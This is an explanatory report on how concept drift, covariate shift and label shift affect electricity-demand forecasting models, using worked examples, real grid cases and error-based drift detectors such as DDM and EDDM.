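# Concept drift in electricity-demand prediction: how it is detected and how it is told apart from covariate shift

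## What are concept drift, covariate shift and label shift?

Electricity-demand forecasting means estimating how much power a grid's customers will draw at a future time, often an hour or a day ahead. Grid operators and power suppliers use these forecasts to decide which power stations to run and how much electricity to buy. Many forecasts come from statistical models that learn from past records how demand varies with temperature, hour of the day, day of the week and recent load.

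An electricity-demand model can become less accurate when conditions differ from those in its training data. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when the weather differs from past weather on record. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and demand changes, as when customers insulate their houses and then respond differently to the same weather. Label shift is a change that starts with the outcome, here demand itself. The three types of change need different remedies.

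### Inputs, outcome and data stream

Let X be the forecaster's inputs and Y the outcome it predicts. X can include many values, such as tomorrow's expected temperature, the hour and yesterday's load, while Y is a single number, the demand. Records keep arriving for as long as the forecaster is in service, and researchers call such an open-ended sequence a data stream. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, point out that a learning system receives two streams: inputs that await a forecast, and completed pairs of input and outcome from which the system can learn. The completed pairs run at least one step behind, since otherwise there would be nothing left to predict. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, describe a cycle in which the model makes a prediction, the true value arrives later and reveals the error, and the new pair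 can then be used to update the model.

Behind the records stands a joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the probability of every combination of input and outcome. Nobody observes it directly; forecasters estimate it from the data. The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting it into factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) is the frequency of each input, such as the share of cold days. P(Y|X) is the distribution of demand for given inputs, which is the relation a forecaster tries to learn. P(Y) is the frequency of each level of demand across all inputs. P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs for a given level of demand, such as the share of high-demand days that were cold.

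Concept drift is a change over time in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and outcome. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input). Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. In machine learning, a "label" is an outcome that falls into classes. The rest of this report uses these definitions, although many authors define the terms differently.

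The more natural way to split the joint distribution depends on whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses P(X)P(Y|X) in the first case and P(Y)P(X|Y) in the second. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the reasoning behind this. It assumes that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect carries no information about how often each cause occurs, so a change in the frequency of the cause is no reason to expect a change in the mechanism. For example, cold weather makes people switch on their heating, but a run of cold days need not change how households react to cold.

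Label shift applies to problems in which the output causes the inputs. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use medical diagnosis as their motivating example. Diseases cause symptoms, so an epidemic can raise the share of patients who have a disease while its symptoms stay the same. Weather and electricity demand fit this pattern badly, because demand does not cause the weather. The wholesale price of electricity would fit better as an input, since demand helps to set it. A forecasting model that uses both temperature and price therefore has both a cause and an effect of demand among its inputs. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, expect such mixtures in many real tasks, so they doubt that a definition of shift should depend on causal direction.

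### One forecaster, three changes

To illustrate the differences, suppose that every day is either cold or mild and that demand is either high or low. At first, P(cold) = 0.2, and demand is high on 60% of cold days and 10% of mild days. The forecaster uses a fixed rule, predicting high demand on cold days and low demand on mild days. Out of 100 days, 20 are cold and 80 are mild. The rule is wrong on the 8 cold days with low demand and the 8 mild days with high demand, an error rate of 0.16.

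Case A is an example of covariate shift. A colder winter raises P(cold) to 0.5, but households respond to cold and mild days exactly as before. The rule is now wrong on 20 of 50 cold days and 5 of 50 mild ones, an error of 0.25.

Case B is an example of concept drift. The weather pattern stays the same, but better insulation halves the chance of high demand on a cold day, from 0.6 to 0.3. The rule is now wrong on 14 of 20 cold days and still wrong on 8 of 80 mild ones, so its error rate is 0.22.

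In case C, high demand becomes more common: P(high) rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The make-up of each group of days stays fixed, with 60% of high-demand days and 10% of low-demand days cold. Out of 100 days, 50 now have high demand, 20 of them mild, and 50 have low demand, 5 of them cold. The rule is wrong on those 25 days, an error of 0.25. This is label shift. (A reader who objects that demand cannot act on the weather may read "cold" as "expensive" and "mild" as "cheap"; the arithmetic is the same.)

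| | P(X): cold | P(Y given X): high on cold days; high on mild days | P(Y): high | P(X given Y): cold among high days; cold among low days | Error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.20 | 0.60; 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60; 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Case A, colder winter | 0.50 | 0.60; 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.86; 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Case B, better insulation | 0.20 | 0.30; 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.43; 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Case C, more high demand | 0.35 | 0.86; 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.60; 0.10 | 0.25 |

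The size of a rise in error is a poor guide to its cause. The colder winter raises the error by nine percentage points and the better insulation by only six, although only the insulation changes the relation that the forecaster learned. The rule errs on 40% of cold days and 10% of mild ones, so its overall error rises when a winter has more cold days. Better insulation raises the error on cold days from 40% to 70%, but cold days are still only a fifth of the total.

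According to *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026), a change in P(X) alone may need no handling, whereas a change in P(Y|X) makes retraining very important. This common advice about retraining is correct for the example. In the colder winter, demand is still high on 60% of cold days, so "high" remains the better prediction for a cold day, and no other rule using the same input would make fewer mistakes. After the insulation, demand is high on only 30% of cold days, so the forecaster should predict "low" on those days too. But a change in P(X) can still do harm even when retraining would not help. A quarter of the forecasts in the colder winter are wrong, so an operator may want more power in reserve.

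This rule is too simple for real forecasting models, which may need retraining after covariate shift. Schölkopf's group warn that learning from limited data may favour simple functions that fit well where inputs were common and badly where they were rare. A demand curve fitted mostly to mild days may be wrong on cold days even though households have not changed their habits. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) describes covariate shift as only correlated with the need to retrain.

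*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) separates "zoom-in" drift, where the data concentrate on part of the range already seen, from "expansionary" drift, where inputs appear that were not in the earlier data. The colder winter in the example is closer to zoom-in drift, since the earlier data include cold days. A temperature below any on record would be expansionary drift, and the old data would contain no direct evidence about demand at that temperature.

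The label shift in case C produces the same error rate as the colder winter, 25 errors per 100 days, but the errors are mostly of the opposite kind. Twenty of them are missed peaks on mild days, whereas 20 of the errors in the colder winter are false alarms on cold days when demand stays low. These failures are very different for a grid operator, who cannot tell from the error rate alone which one has occurred.

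Label shift also disturbs the neat division between the categories. The definition holds P(X|Y) fixed, yet P(Y|X) moves from 0.60 to 0.86 on cold days and from 0.10 to 0.31 on mild ones. Bayes' rule shows why. Written in odds (the probability of high demand divided by that of low demand), it is:

odds of high demand given the weather = [P(weather|high) / P(weather|low)] × [P(high) / P(low)]

Under label shift the first bracket stays constant and the second rises from 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the odds of high demand quadruple in any weather. On cold days the odds rise from 1.5 to 6, which gives a probability of 6/7 (about 0.86). On mild days they rise from 1/9 to 4/9, which gives a probability of 4/13 (about 0.31).

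González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, conclude that P(Y|X) changes here even though the meaning of class membership does not, so a classifier's probabilities need recalibrating after such a shift. Case C is therefore both label shift and concept drift. Covariate shift, however, excludes concept drift by definition, because it requires a constant P(Y|X).

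Label shift and covariate shift can also coincide, but only in special cases. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of inputs that completely determine the outcome. If demand were high on every cold day and on no mild day, the odds of high demand would be infinite on cold days and zero on mild ones, so multiplying them by four would change nothing. Each extra cold day would add one high-demand day, and both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) would stay the same. Electricity demand is never that predictable, so the example matters mainly because it shows that the definitions can overlap.

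In the table, the share of high-demand days, P(Y), changes in all three cases, to 0.35, 0.14 and 0.50, but only one case is label shift. González and colleagues stress that a change in P(Y) counts as label shift only if P(X|Y) is unchanged. An analyst who sees only that average demand has risen can therefore infer almost nothing about which kind of change took place.

### Rival vocabularies

The literature does not always use these terms in the same way, and the largest difference concerns "concept drift" itself. Gama and colleagues define it as any change in P(X,Y) between two points in time. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) adopt the same definition in *Learning under Concept Drift* and note that a growing number of publications do so. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) still use it in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, where they call the joint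 distribution the "concept" and any change in it a drift. In this broad sense, all three cases above are concept drift, including the colder winter. An older usage is closer to the narrow sense. In *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, Widmer and Kubat (1996) used the term for changes in the target concept caused by a changing hidden context.

Authors who use the broad sense distinguish between "real" and "virtual" drift. Real drift is a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes. Virtual drift is a change in P(X), but its exact definition varies. Gama and colleagues first describe it as a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, then define it for their paper simply as a change in P(X). They also list older meanings, including one in which virtual drift comes from incomplete data rather than a change in the world. *CaDrift* (2026) and *Learner-based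 Concept Drift Detection* (2026) both treat virtual drift and covariate shift as synonyms. The latter gives the example of a weather model that learned from autumn data and then receives winter data, and it uses "mixed drift" for changes in both P(X) and P(Y|X). Cerqueira and colleagues allow virtual drift to occur together with a change in P(Y|X) and state that their categories are not mutually exclusive.

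Lu and colleagues avoid some of this by numbering the sources of drift. Source I is a change in P(X) only, Source II a change in P(Y|X) only, and Source III a change in both, which they consider common in applications. Eight years earlier, Moreno-Torres and colleagues had thought joint changes rarer than the others and so hard that they considered them "impossible to solve". Joint change is hard to regard as rare for a grid, where winters differ from year to year while the housing stock is also changing.

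Webb and colleagues use "class drift" for any change in P(Y|X) and "covariate drift" for any change in P(X), and add the word "pure" when the other factor stays constant. Pure covariate drift is therefore covariate shift as defined above. The scheme is useful because a change in both factors can have both names. They also distinguish changes by scope. The insulation in case B alters the relation only on cold days, so it is "subconcept drift", while the label shift in case C alters it in all weather and is therefore "full-concept drift". The colder winter is pure covariate drift in this scheme, but in that of González and colleagues it has the pattern of "mixed" covariate shift, because P(Y) changes along with P(X).

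The usual definition is reversed most sharply for problems in which outcomes cause inputs. Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, defines concept shift as a change in P(X|Y) and develops a test for it that runs while the data arrive. The example is the diagnosis of cold, flu and Covid-19, where a change in how common the diseases are is label shift and a new variant that brings different symptoms is concept shift. The definition suits diagnosis because P(X|Y) describes the disease. Vovk limits it to problems in which the label causes the input. If it were applied to the demand example, it would classify the colder winter as concept shift, because the share of cold days among high-demand days rises from 0.60 to 0.86.

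| | Case A, colder winter | Case B, better insulation | Case C, more high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gama and colleagues | virtual drift | real drift | real drift, with a change in P(X) |
| Lu and colleagues | Source I | Source II | Source III |
| Webb and colleagues | pure covariate drift | pure class drift | class drift and covariate drift |
| Moreno-Torres and colleagues | covariate shift | concept shift | prior probability shift, if demand causes the input |
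| Vovk, applied mechanically | concept shift and label shift | concept shift and label shift | label shift only |

"Prior probability shift" in the table is the most common synonym for label shift. González and colleagues also found "target shift", "global drift" and several others. Some published definitions contradict the usual ones. For example, Moreno-Torres and colleagues cite a paper that defines covariate shift by a change in P(Y|X), which most other definitions require to stay constant. The safest way to interpret any paper on drift is to check its formula for which factor changes and which stays fixed.

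### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

The definitions so far compare two points in time but don't describe how the change between them happens. Cerqueira and colleagues describe a drift by the positions in the stream where it begins and ends. These are the same in a sudden (or abrupt) drift, while a gradual drift has a period in between when the old and new distributions coexist and records come increasingly from the new one. Many authors add incremental drift, in which a single distribution keeps changing in small steps. In Gama and colleagues' example of a sensor in a chemical plant, replacing the sensor with one of a different calibration causes sudden drift, and slow wear causes incremental drift. They treat a single odd reading as an outlier, not as drift.

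Better insulation would reach houses gradually, so the drift in case B would in practice be slow. Let f be the progress of the change, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The chance of high demand on a cold day is then 0.6 − 0.3f, and the error of the fixed rule is 0.16 + 0.06f. Once f passes one third, high demand on a cold day is less likely than not, and the rule is no longer the best one. The error at f = 1/3 is 0.18, only two percentage points above its starting value. A sudden drift of the same total size would raise the error immediately to 0.22.

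Gradual and incremental drift can also be hard to tell apart in this example. Halfway through the change, half of the cold days might follow the old relation and half the new (gradual drift), or all of them might follow an intermediate one (incremental drift). If days are independent, both give a 45% chance of high demand on a cold day, so the records look alike. Definitions also vary. Webb and colleagues use "gradual" for any drift that moves only a limited distance in a given time, and call the mixture of old and new "probabilistic drift". In their scheme, a drift can be incremental, probabilistic or both.

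Recurring drift is the return of an earlier distribution, for example at weekends. Widmer and Kubat's algorithms store descriptions of old concepts and reuse them when a former context reappears, so the model does not have to relearn them. Webb and colleagues call drift cyclical when the concepts return in a fixed order, as the seasons do.

Read and Žliobaitė, by contrast, reserve "concept drift" for unforeseeable change, and regard summer heat and winter cold as part of the concept. For a demand forecaster, whether seasonal change counts as concept drift depends partly on the model's inputs. If households respond differently to the same temperature in January and July, and temperature is the only input, P(Y|X) changes twice a year. If the month is also an input, a single unchanging P(Y|X) can cover both responses, and only P(X) changes with the seasons.

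## Which changes in electricity demand are concept drift?

Inputs other than the month can also turn concept drift into covariate shift. Whether a change in demand is concept drift often depends on the model's inputs as well as on what customers did, so the same event can be concept drift for one forecasting model and covariate shift for another.

### Hidden variables

Let U be a hidden variable, meaning a cause of demand that is missing from the model's inputs. For any input x and outcome y, the rules of probability give:

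P(y|x) = Σ_u P(y,u|x) = Σ_u P(y|x,u) P(u|x)

The first step adds up the probabilities that y occurs together with each possible value u. The second splits each of these into the probability of u given x and the probability of y given x and u. P(y|x) is therefore an average of P(y|x,u) over the values of U, weighted by how common each value is at input x. If the weights change, the average can change even though every P(y|x,u) stays fixed. Such a change is concept drift for a model without U, but covariate shift for a model that has U among its inputs, because only the input distribution P(x,u) has changed.

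Case B, the better insulation, fits this pattern if each record describes one district on one day and a district is either insulated or not. Suppose that on cold days demand is high 70% of the time in uninsulated districts and 20% of the time in insulated ones, and that on mild days it is high 10% of the time in both. At first 20% of districts are insulated, and later 80% are:

P(high|cold) at first = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

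P(high|cold) later = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30

These figures are the same as in case B, although the response to cold within each kind of district has not changed. A model that includes insulation would predict high demand only for cold days in uninsulated districts. Out of every 100 records at first, it would be wrong on 4.8 of the 16 from cold days in uninsulated districts, 0.8 of the 4 from cold days in insulated districts and 8 of the 80 from mild days.

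| Rule | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Weather only, never retrained | 0.160 | 0.220 |
| Weather only, retrained | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| Weather and insulation, never retrained | 0.136 | 0.124 |

The model that uses insulation as an input needs no retraining, and its error falls because demand on cold days is easier to predict in insulated districts. Retraining the weather-only model recovers most of its lost accuracy, but it remains less accurate than the model that uses insulation.

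A change in U causes drift only where U affects demand. In this example, remote working does not affect demand on mild days, so P(y|mild) does not drift. Because the weights are P(u|x) rather than P(u), P(y|cold) could drift even if the overall share of remote working stayed the same, for instance if employees worked from home as often as before but moved those days to cold weather.

Many of the causes energy researchers list under concept drift are hidden variables of this kind. *Adaptively coping with concept drifts in energy time series forecasting using profiles* (Heidrich, Ludwig and colleagues, 2022) names new staff, a pandemic, a renovation and additional solar panels. *Data-Driven Machine Learning Models for Complex Building Energy Load Predictions* (Derzsi, Stinner and colleagues, 2024) treats the March 2020 closure of a German daycare centre as sudden drift and the continuing addition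 of buildings to a Munich heating network as gradual drift. The models in that study had weather, calendar and recent load as inputs, but not the closure or the number of connected buildings.

### Rooftop solar

Solar panels on a roof reduce what the building draws from the grid, so grid operators have to treat their output as a reduction in demand. As panels spread, the same temperature and hour come with lower midday demand. A simple formula is:

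grid demand = total consumption − installed capacity × output per unit of capacity

Suppose customers consume 14,000 MW at noon on a certain kind of day, and each megawatt of solar panels yields 0.6 MW in clear weather. If installed capacity grows from 1,000 MW to 5,000 MW, grid demand at noon on a clear day falls from 13,400 MW to 11,000 MW. A model trained on the earlier period with only temperature and hour as inputs now forecasts 2,400 MW too much at that hour, but its forecasts after sunset are as accurate as before. If installed capacity and sunshine are also inputs, the same formula holds in both periods, and the growth in panels is a shift in one input, capacity. The model needs sunshine as an input because panels yield 0.1 MW per megawatt under thick cloud, so the same growth lowers demand by only 400 MW.

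ISO New England, which runs the grid in six states, reports in *Solar Power Impact* that solar capacity there grew from less than 80 MW in 2010 to about 7,300 MW by the end of 2023, most of it in small systems. On 20 April 2025, grid demand fell to a record low of 5,318 MW. The operator estimates that demand would have been more than twice as high without these small systems, according to Energy Policy Update's *New England's solar duck curve accelerates, deepens* (2025). Solar also moves the peak later in the day. During the heat wave of June 2025, grid demand peaked at 26,024 MW at around 6:45 in the evening, according to Acadia Center (2025), a clean-energy advocacy group. Counting the consumption met by rooftop panels, the peak was about 28,460 MW and came at 3:40 in the afternoon.

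The time of day when demand is lowest has also changed. ISO New England's *Sunny spring days push grid demand to new lows* (2025) reports that grid demand, which used to be lowest at night, was lower during daylight on 69 of the first 151 days of 2025. ISO New England's *2025 Annual Markets Report* (2026) gives a longer comparison for grid demand minus the output of large wind and solar plants and other renewables. The daily minimum of this net demand occurred between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. on 7% of days in 2021 and 51% in 2025, while the average evening rise steepened from 467 to 826 MW per hour.

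In that report, the market monitor still found no discernible loss of accuracy in the day-ahead forecast. ISO New England has included rooftop solar in its daily forecasting models since 2019, so the derivation predicts this result. But the operator was also improving its forecasting tools over the same years, so this isn't a clean test. A better test would run models with and without solar on the same days.

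Many of the remaining solar errors are not drift. ISO New England finds that when the day-ahead demand forecast is too high, part of the reason is typically that solar panels produced more than expected. On such a day the sunshine forecast was wrong, but the relation between sunshine and demand may not have changed.

### When an extra input does not help

The remedy is weakest when the new values of U lie outside past data. Suppose in the solar example that the training data stopped at a capacity of 5,000 MW and capacity then grows to 8,000 MW. The formula gives 9,200 MW for a clear noon, which is right as long as each new panel yields as much as the old ones. A model built from decision trees, which split the data into groups and predict an average for each, would still forecast about 11,000 MW. Both models use the correct capacity as an input, but only the formula specifies how demand changes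 above 5,000 MW.

Every concept drift disappears if the date is also an input, because a single relation P(Y|X, date) then covers all of history and by definition never changes. But tomorrow's date is never in the training data, so adding the date helps with tomorrow's forecast only if the change follows a trend.

Adding an input to a model also requires measuring it. ISO New England, the region's grid operator, cannot monitor rooftop solar output in real time. Since 2024 it has required local distribution companies to report the panels and batteries connected to their systems, according to *ISO-NE expands accounting, forecasting of distributed energy resources*.

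Finally, P(y|x,u) may itself change. Cheap midday power has led some owners of energy storage in New England to charge at midday instead of overnight, although ISO New England describes the effect on total load as modest. If this practice grows, midday demand will change even for the same panel capacity, and a model that includes capacity will have concept drift again. The number of batteries could then be added as an input.

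### The French lockdown and the energy crisis

The best-documented sudden drift in national demand came with the French lockdown of spring 2020. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) tested a generalised additive model, the kind that the French supplier EDF uses. Such a model adds up a separate smooth curve for each input or pair of inputs. The inputs were the day of the week, the time of year, summer or winter clock time, several measures of temperature, a long-term trend, and the load one day and one week earlier. They trained the model on data from January 2012 to August 2019.

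| Test period | Mean absolute percentage error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 1.39% | 1,085 MW |
| 16 March to 15 April 2020 | 4.83% | 2,961 MW |
| 16 April to 7 June 2020 | 3.12% | 1,753 MW |

The model kept overestimating demand. Unusual weather is a poor explanation, since temperature was an input and the training data covered more than seven earlier springs. The previous day's load was also an input, so the model had data on the fall in demand. The relation between the inputs and demand had changed, and so had the inputs, because recent loads were lower.

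During lockdown, the daily profile of demand came to resemble a Saturday's. Obst and colleagues applied the model's Saturday settings to every day, but this increased the error, to 6.09% in the first month and 8.40% afterwards. The lagged load probably explains part of the failure. Demand normally falls from Friday to Saturday, so the Saturday settings include a drop from the day before, but in lockdown demand had already dropped.

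When they adjusted the model's coefficients to the lockdown data, only those on past load moved noticeably. In the evening half-hour they examined, the effect of the previous day's load fell for working days, most of all Mondays, and rose for weekends. The response to temperature may also have changed. Their procedure takes a limited number of small steps from the old coefficients, and those on past load may have moved first because load values are in the tens of thousands of megawatts.

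A lockdown indicator would not have helped, because it would have been zero on every day in the training data. The closest substitute was data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. On 16 and 17 March, a French model corrected with Italian data had a root mean squared error of 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the standard model.

The energy crisis of 2022–23 produced a longer change. In *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023), Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues modelled French demand from temperature and time of year, using data from 2014 to 2018. From 10 October 2022 to 1 March 2023, demand averaged 10.6% below the model's predictions. The French grid operator estimated a 9% fall for that winter. An algorithm that searches for changes in the average residual ranked the start of this period and the first lockdown as the two most important breaks since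 2018.

In the same study, Doumèche and colleagues also tested the hidden-variable idea directly. They used mobile-phone network data to build a "work index", which tracks how many people are at their workplaces, and added it to forecasting models. The error of the best forecast, a combination of several models, fell from 1.4 to 1.16 GW. Holidays also support the idea. Demand is unusually low on those days, but when the researchers plotted it against the work index, holidays followed the same relation as ordinary days. The work index thus accounts for part of two changes that look unrelated in a model with only weather and calendar variables.

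Adding an index of workplace attendance to the version of the additive model that did not update itself reduced the error only from 2.3 to 2.17 GW, so the index supplied only part of what was missing. It would not capture households turning down the heating because of prices or government appeals, and the researchers say they cannot yet separate the effect of remote working from those of economic growth and employment. Retail prices would be another natural input, but energy prices had reached levels not seen in decades, so recent records contained little evidence about how customers would respond.

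### Data centres and the limits of recent load

US electricity demand grew by about 1.7% a year between 2020 and 2025, against 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2019, and the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, attributes the growth to data centres. For a model with only weather and calendar inputs, this is concept drift. For a day-ahead model that also has yesterday's load as an input, such slow growth should do little harm, because yesterday's load already includes the data centres that were running yesterday. Recent load stands in for many hidden variables at once, but it works less well when something changes how demand responds to weather, as solar does, or when the change happens within a day.

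Data centres can cause changes of the second sort. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, warns in its white paper on large loads, *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026), that data on these customers are often incomplete or lack hourly detail, and that short-term forecasting methods may miss rapid changes that result from business decisions. Data-centre operators are reluctant to share details of their consumption for commercial and security reasons. They can also change hardware and software after connection, so even if a model includes a site's capacity, the relationship between that capacity and demand may later change. This argument rests on missing data, not on a measured rise in forecast error, so the size of the effect on day-ahead forecasts is uncertain.

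A single large transfer of load to back-up power is better treated as an outlier than as concept drift, unless such transfers become frequent enough to change the usual distribution of demand. For example, at 07:56 on 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of load in the Dominion zone, in and around Virginia, switched to back-up power after a fault on a transmission line. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls it the largest such transfer that PJM, the region's grid operator, has experienced. No weather or calendar input could have predicted it.

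Planning forecasts need separate treatment because their errors can come from wrong assumptions about future inputs. Power Magazine reports that PJM describes its 20-year forecast as separate from the daily and weekly forecasts that its operators use. From 2026, PJM also publishes a yearly check on the data-centre part of the long-term forecast, according to Boyd (2026). An error in that part may mean that a developer never built a planned site, which does not show whether P(Y|X) has changed for tomorrow's forecast. In 2024, New England's operator expected annual consumption to rise by 17% over the decade, and in 2025 it expected a rise of 11%. Its 2026 forecast is lower again, and Utility Dive reports that it assumes slower adoption of electric vehicles and heat pumps because of changes in government policy. These revisions concern the future values of inputs.

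### A classification

The table assumes a day-ahead model whose inputs are temperature, hour, day of the week, time of year and yesterday's load.

| Change | Type of change for this model | Input that could absorb it | Are the new values in past data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat wave | Covariate shift, if customers respond to heat as before | Temperature over the preceding days | Yes, unless it breaks records |
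| Public holiday | Short, recurring concept drift | Holiday calendar | Yes |
| 2020 lockdown | Sudden concept drift, with a shift in recent load | Workplace attendance | Not at first |
| 2022–23 price crisis | Concept drift, with a shift in recent load | Retail prices, workplace attendance | Partly |
| Rooftop solar | Gradual concept drift around midday | Installed capacity and sunshine | Up to the highest past capacity |
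| Electric vehicles | Gradual concept drift in charging hours | Number of vehicles, charging tariffs | Up to the highest past number |
| Heat pumps | Gradual concept drift, mainly in cold weather | Number of heat pumps | Up to the highest past number |
| Large data centres | Concept drift, often in steps | Metered or scheduled load of each site | Often not |

Buildings store heat during a heat wave, so the third hot day may bring more air conditioning than the first at the same temperature. For a model that uses only the current temperature, that is a change in P(Y|X). The French model avoids it by including averages of past temperatures. A record load alone is also weak evidence for the type of change, because hot weather and new customers can both produce one. *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that hourly load in Texas averaged a record 74.5 GW in the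 week of 22 August 2026, but only a comparison at equal temperatures would separate the two causes.

Whether holidays count as concept drift depends on which periods the analyst compares. Christmas week differs from the week before it, but one year has about as many holidays as the next, so the weights P(u|x) barely change from year to year. Holidays are also foreseeable, so they are not drift under Read and Žliobaitė's definition.

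Heat pumps have the opposite effect from insulation, making demand more sensitive to cold. In New England this is still mostly a prediction. ISO New England expects electric heating to add as much as 3,830 MW to the winter peak by 2034, but it has not yet observed a clear rise in the variability of seasonal load.

### Where label shift fits

New sources of demand rarely leave P(X|Y) fixed, as label shift requires. Suppose that data centres which run around the clock quadruple the odds of high demand in any weather. This gives the same P(Y|X) as case C, 0.86 on cold days and 0.31 on mild ones. But in case C the share of cold days also rises from 0.20 to 0.35, which data centres would not cause. If the share stays at 0.20, high demand occurs on about 42% of days, and cold days make up 41% of these instead of 60%. Both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) have changed, so this is concept drift without label shift.

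Part of the label-shift method is still useful here. If a new load multiplies the odds of high demand by roughly the same factor in all weather, an analyst can correct each forecast probability by multiplying its odds by that factor, instead of learning a new relation for each input. The correction will fail for solar panels or heat pumps, whose effects depend strongly on the hour and the weather.

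Label shift can also come from the way an analyst selects data. Because peaks are rare, someone training a model to predict them might keep every high-demand day and only a quarter of the others. In the original example, this would reduce the 100 days to 20 of each kind, with 12 cold days among the high-demand ones and 2 among the rest. In this sample, 12 of the 14 cold days (86%) have high demand, although the true figure is 60%. Since the selection depended only on demand, P(X|Y) is unchanged and the label-shift correction is exact. Dividing the odds of 6 by 4 gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%.

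To estimate how many households own an electric car, an analyst might train a classifier to recognise charging in meter readings. This reverses the roles in demand forecasting: load is the input and ownership is the outcome, so the outcome causes the input. If more people buy electric cars but charge them in the same way, label shift describes the change well. A demand forecaster can then use the estimated number of owners as a variable that was previously hidden.

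## How is drift detected from a forecaster's errors?

The simplest way to look for drift is to monitor the forecaster's residuals, which grow when drift makes the forecasts worse. Detectors that do this form the largest category in the review by Lu and colleagues. These detectors work with any forecasting model because they need only the forecasts and the true demand, but a rise in the error rate doesn't show what caused it.

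### Test-then-train evaluation

A model usually fits the records it has learned from better than new ones, so its errors on training data are a poor guide. Test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation, tests the model on each record before the record enters the training data. Once the true demand arrives, the detector receives the loss, a measure of how wrong the forecast was. After i records the prequential error is:

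P(i) = (1/i) Σ L(y_k, ŷ_k), summed over k = 1, …, i

Here y_k is the true demand, ŷ_k the forecast and L the loss. If the forecast is only whether demand will be high or low, L is 1 when the forecast is wrong and 0 when it is right. For forecasts in megawatts, L can be the absolute or squared residual.

Estimating an error rate precisely takes a lot of data. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2013), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, calculate that 18,444 independent records are enough to put the estimate within one percentage point of the true rate with 95% probability. Collecting that many at one per half-hour takes more than a year. A useful detector has to raise an alarm on much weaker evidence, so it will sometimes be wrong.

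### DDM

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced in 2004, counts wrong forecasts. If p_i is the error rate after i records, its standard deviation is:

s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i)

DDM stores the values of p and s from when p_i + s_i was lowest as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2s_min and an alarm when p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3s_min. After an alarm, a new model learns only from the records since the warning. If the error falls back before reaching the alarm level, DDM treats the warning as false.

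Suppose that the rule from the cold-and-mild example now issues a forecast every half-hour, with the same error rates as before and independent errors. After 1,000 half-hours, p_min = 0.16 and:

s_min = √(0.16 × 0.84 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0116

The warning level is therefore about 0.183 and the alarm level about 0.195. If the error rate then changes to e, the expected overall rate after m further half-hours is:

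p = (160 + e × m) / (1,000 + m)

In the colder winter, e = 0.25, and DDM raises the alarm after 370 half-hours (about 8 days), when p is 0.1843 and s is 0.0105, a sum of 0.1948. After the insulation, e = 0.22, and the sum takes 737 half-hours (about 15 days) to reach the same level, with p at 0.1855 and s at 0.0093. DDM therefore reacts sooner to the colder winter, although only the insulation changes the relation between weather and demand.

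The alarm in the colder winter would also make DDM discard valid data. The warning comes after about 156 half-hours, so DDM would train a new model on some 215 records and drop everything before the warning, even though the earlier records still correctly describe how households respond to cold.

These delays are based on expected numbers of errors. In a single stream, chance would typically move the alarm earlier or later by roughly 140 half-hours in the colder winter and 370 after the insulation. The alarm level is also less strict than "three standard deviations" suggests, because s_i is added to p_i on the left of the inequality. In the colder winter, the alarm comes when the error rate itself has risen by only 2.1 times s_min.

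DDM measures the error rate from a fixed starting point, so old records dilute new ones. If the change comes after 10,000 half-hours instead of 1,000, the alarm level falls to 0.171, but the delays grow to about 900 and 1,430 half-hours. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, a later variant, RDDM, discards the oldest records for this reason.

To use DDM on a load forecast in megawatts, an analyst must decide which residuals count as errors. If residuals follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 300 MW, a tolerance of 420 MW classes about 16% of forecasts as errors, as in the example. Using a tolerance discards information about the size of errors, since a residual of 430 MW counts the same as one of 2,400 MW.

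### EDDM

The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) was designed for gradual drift. It measures the number of records between one error and the next, which shrinks as errors become more frequent. Let p′ be the average distance so far and s′ its standard deviation. EDDM stores the values p′_max and s′_max from the moment when p′ + 2s′ was highest, and computes:

(p′ + 2s′) / (p′_max + 2s′_max)

A ratio below 0.95 is a warning and one below 0.90 is an alarm.

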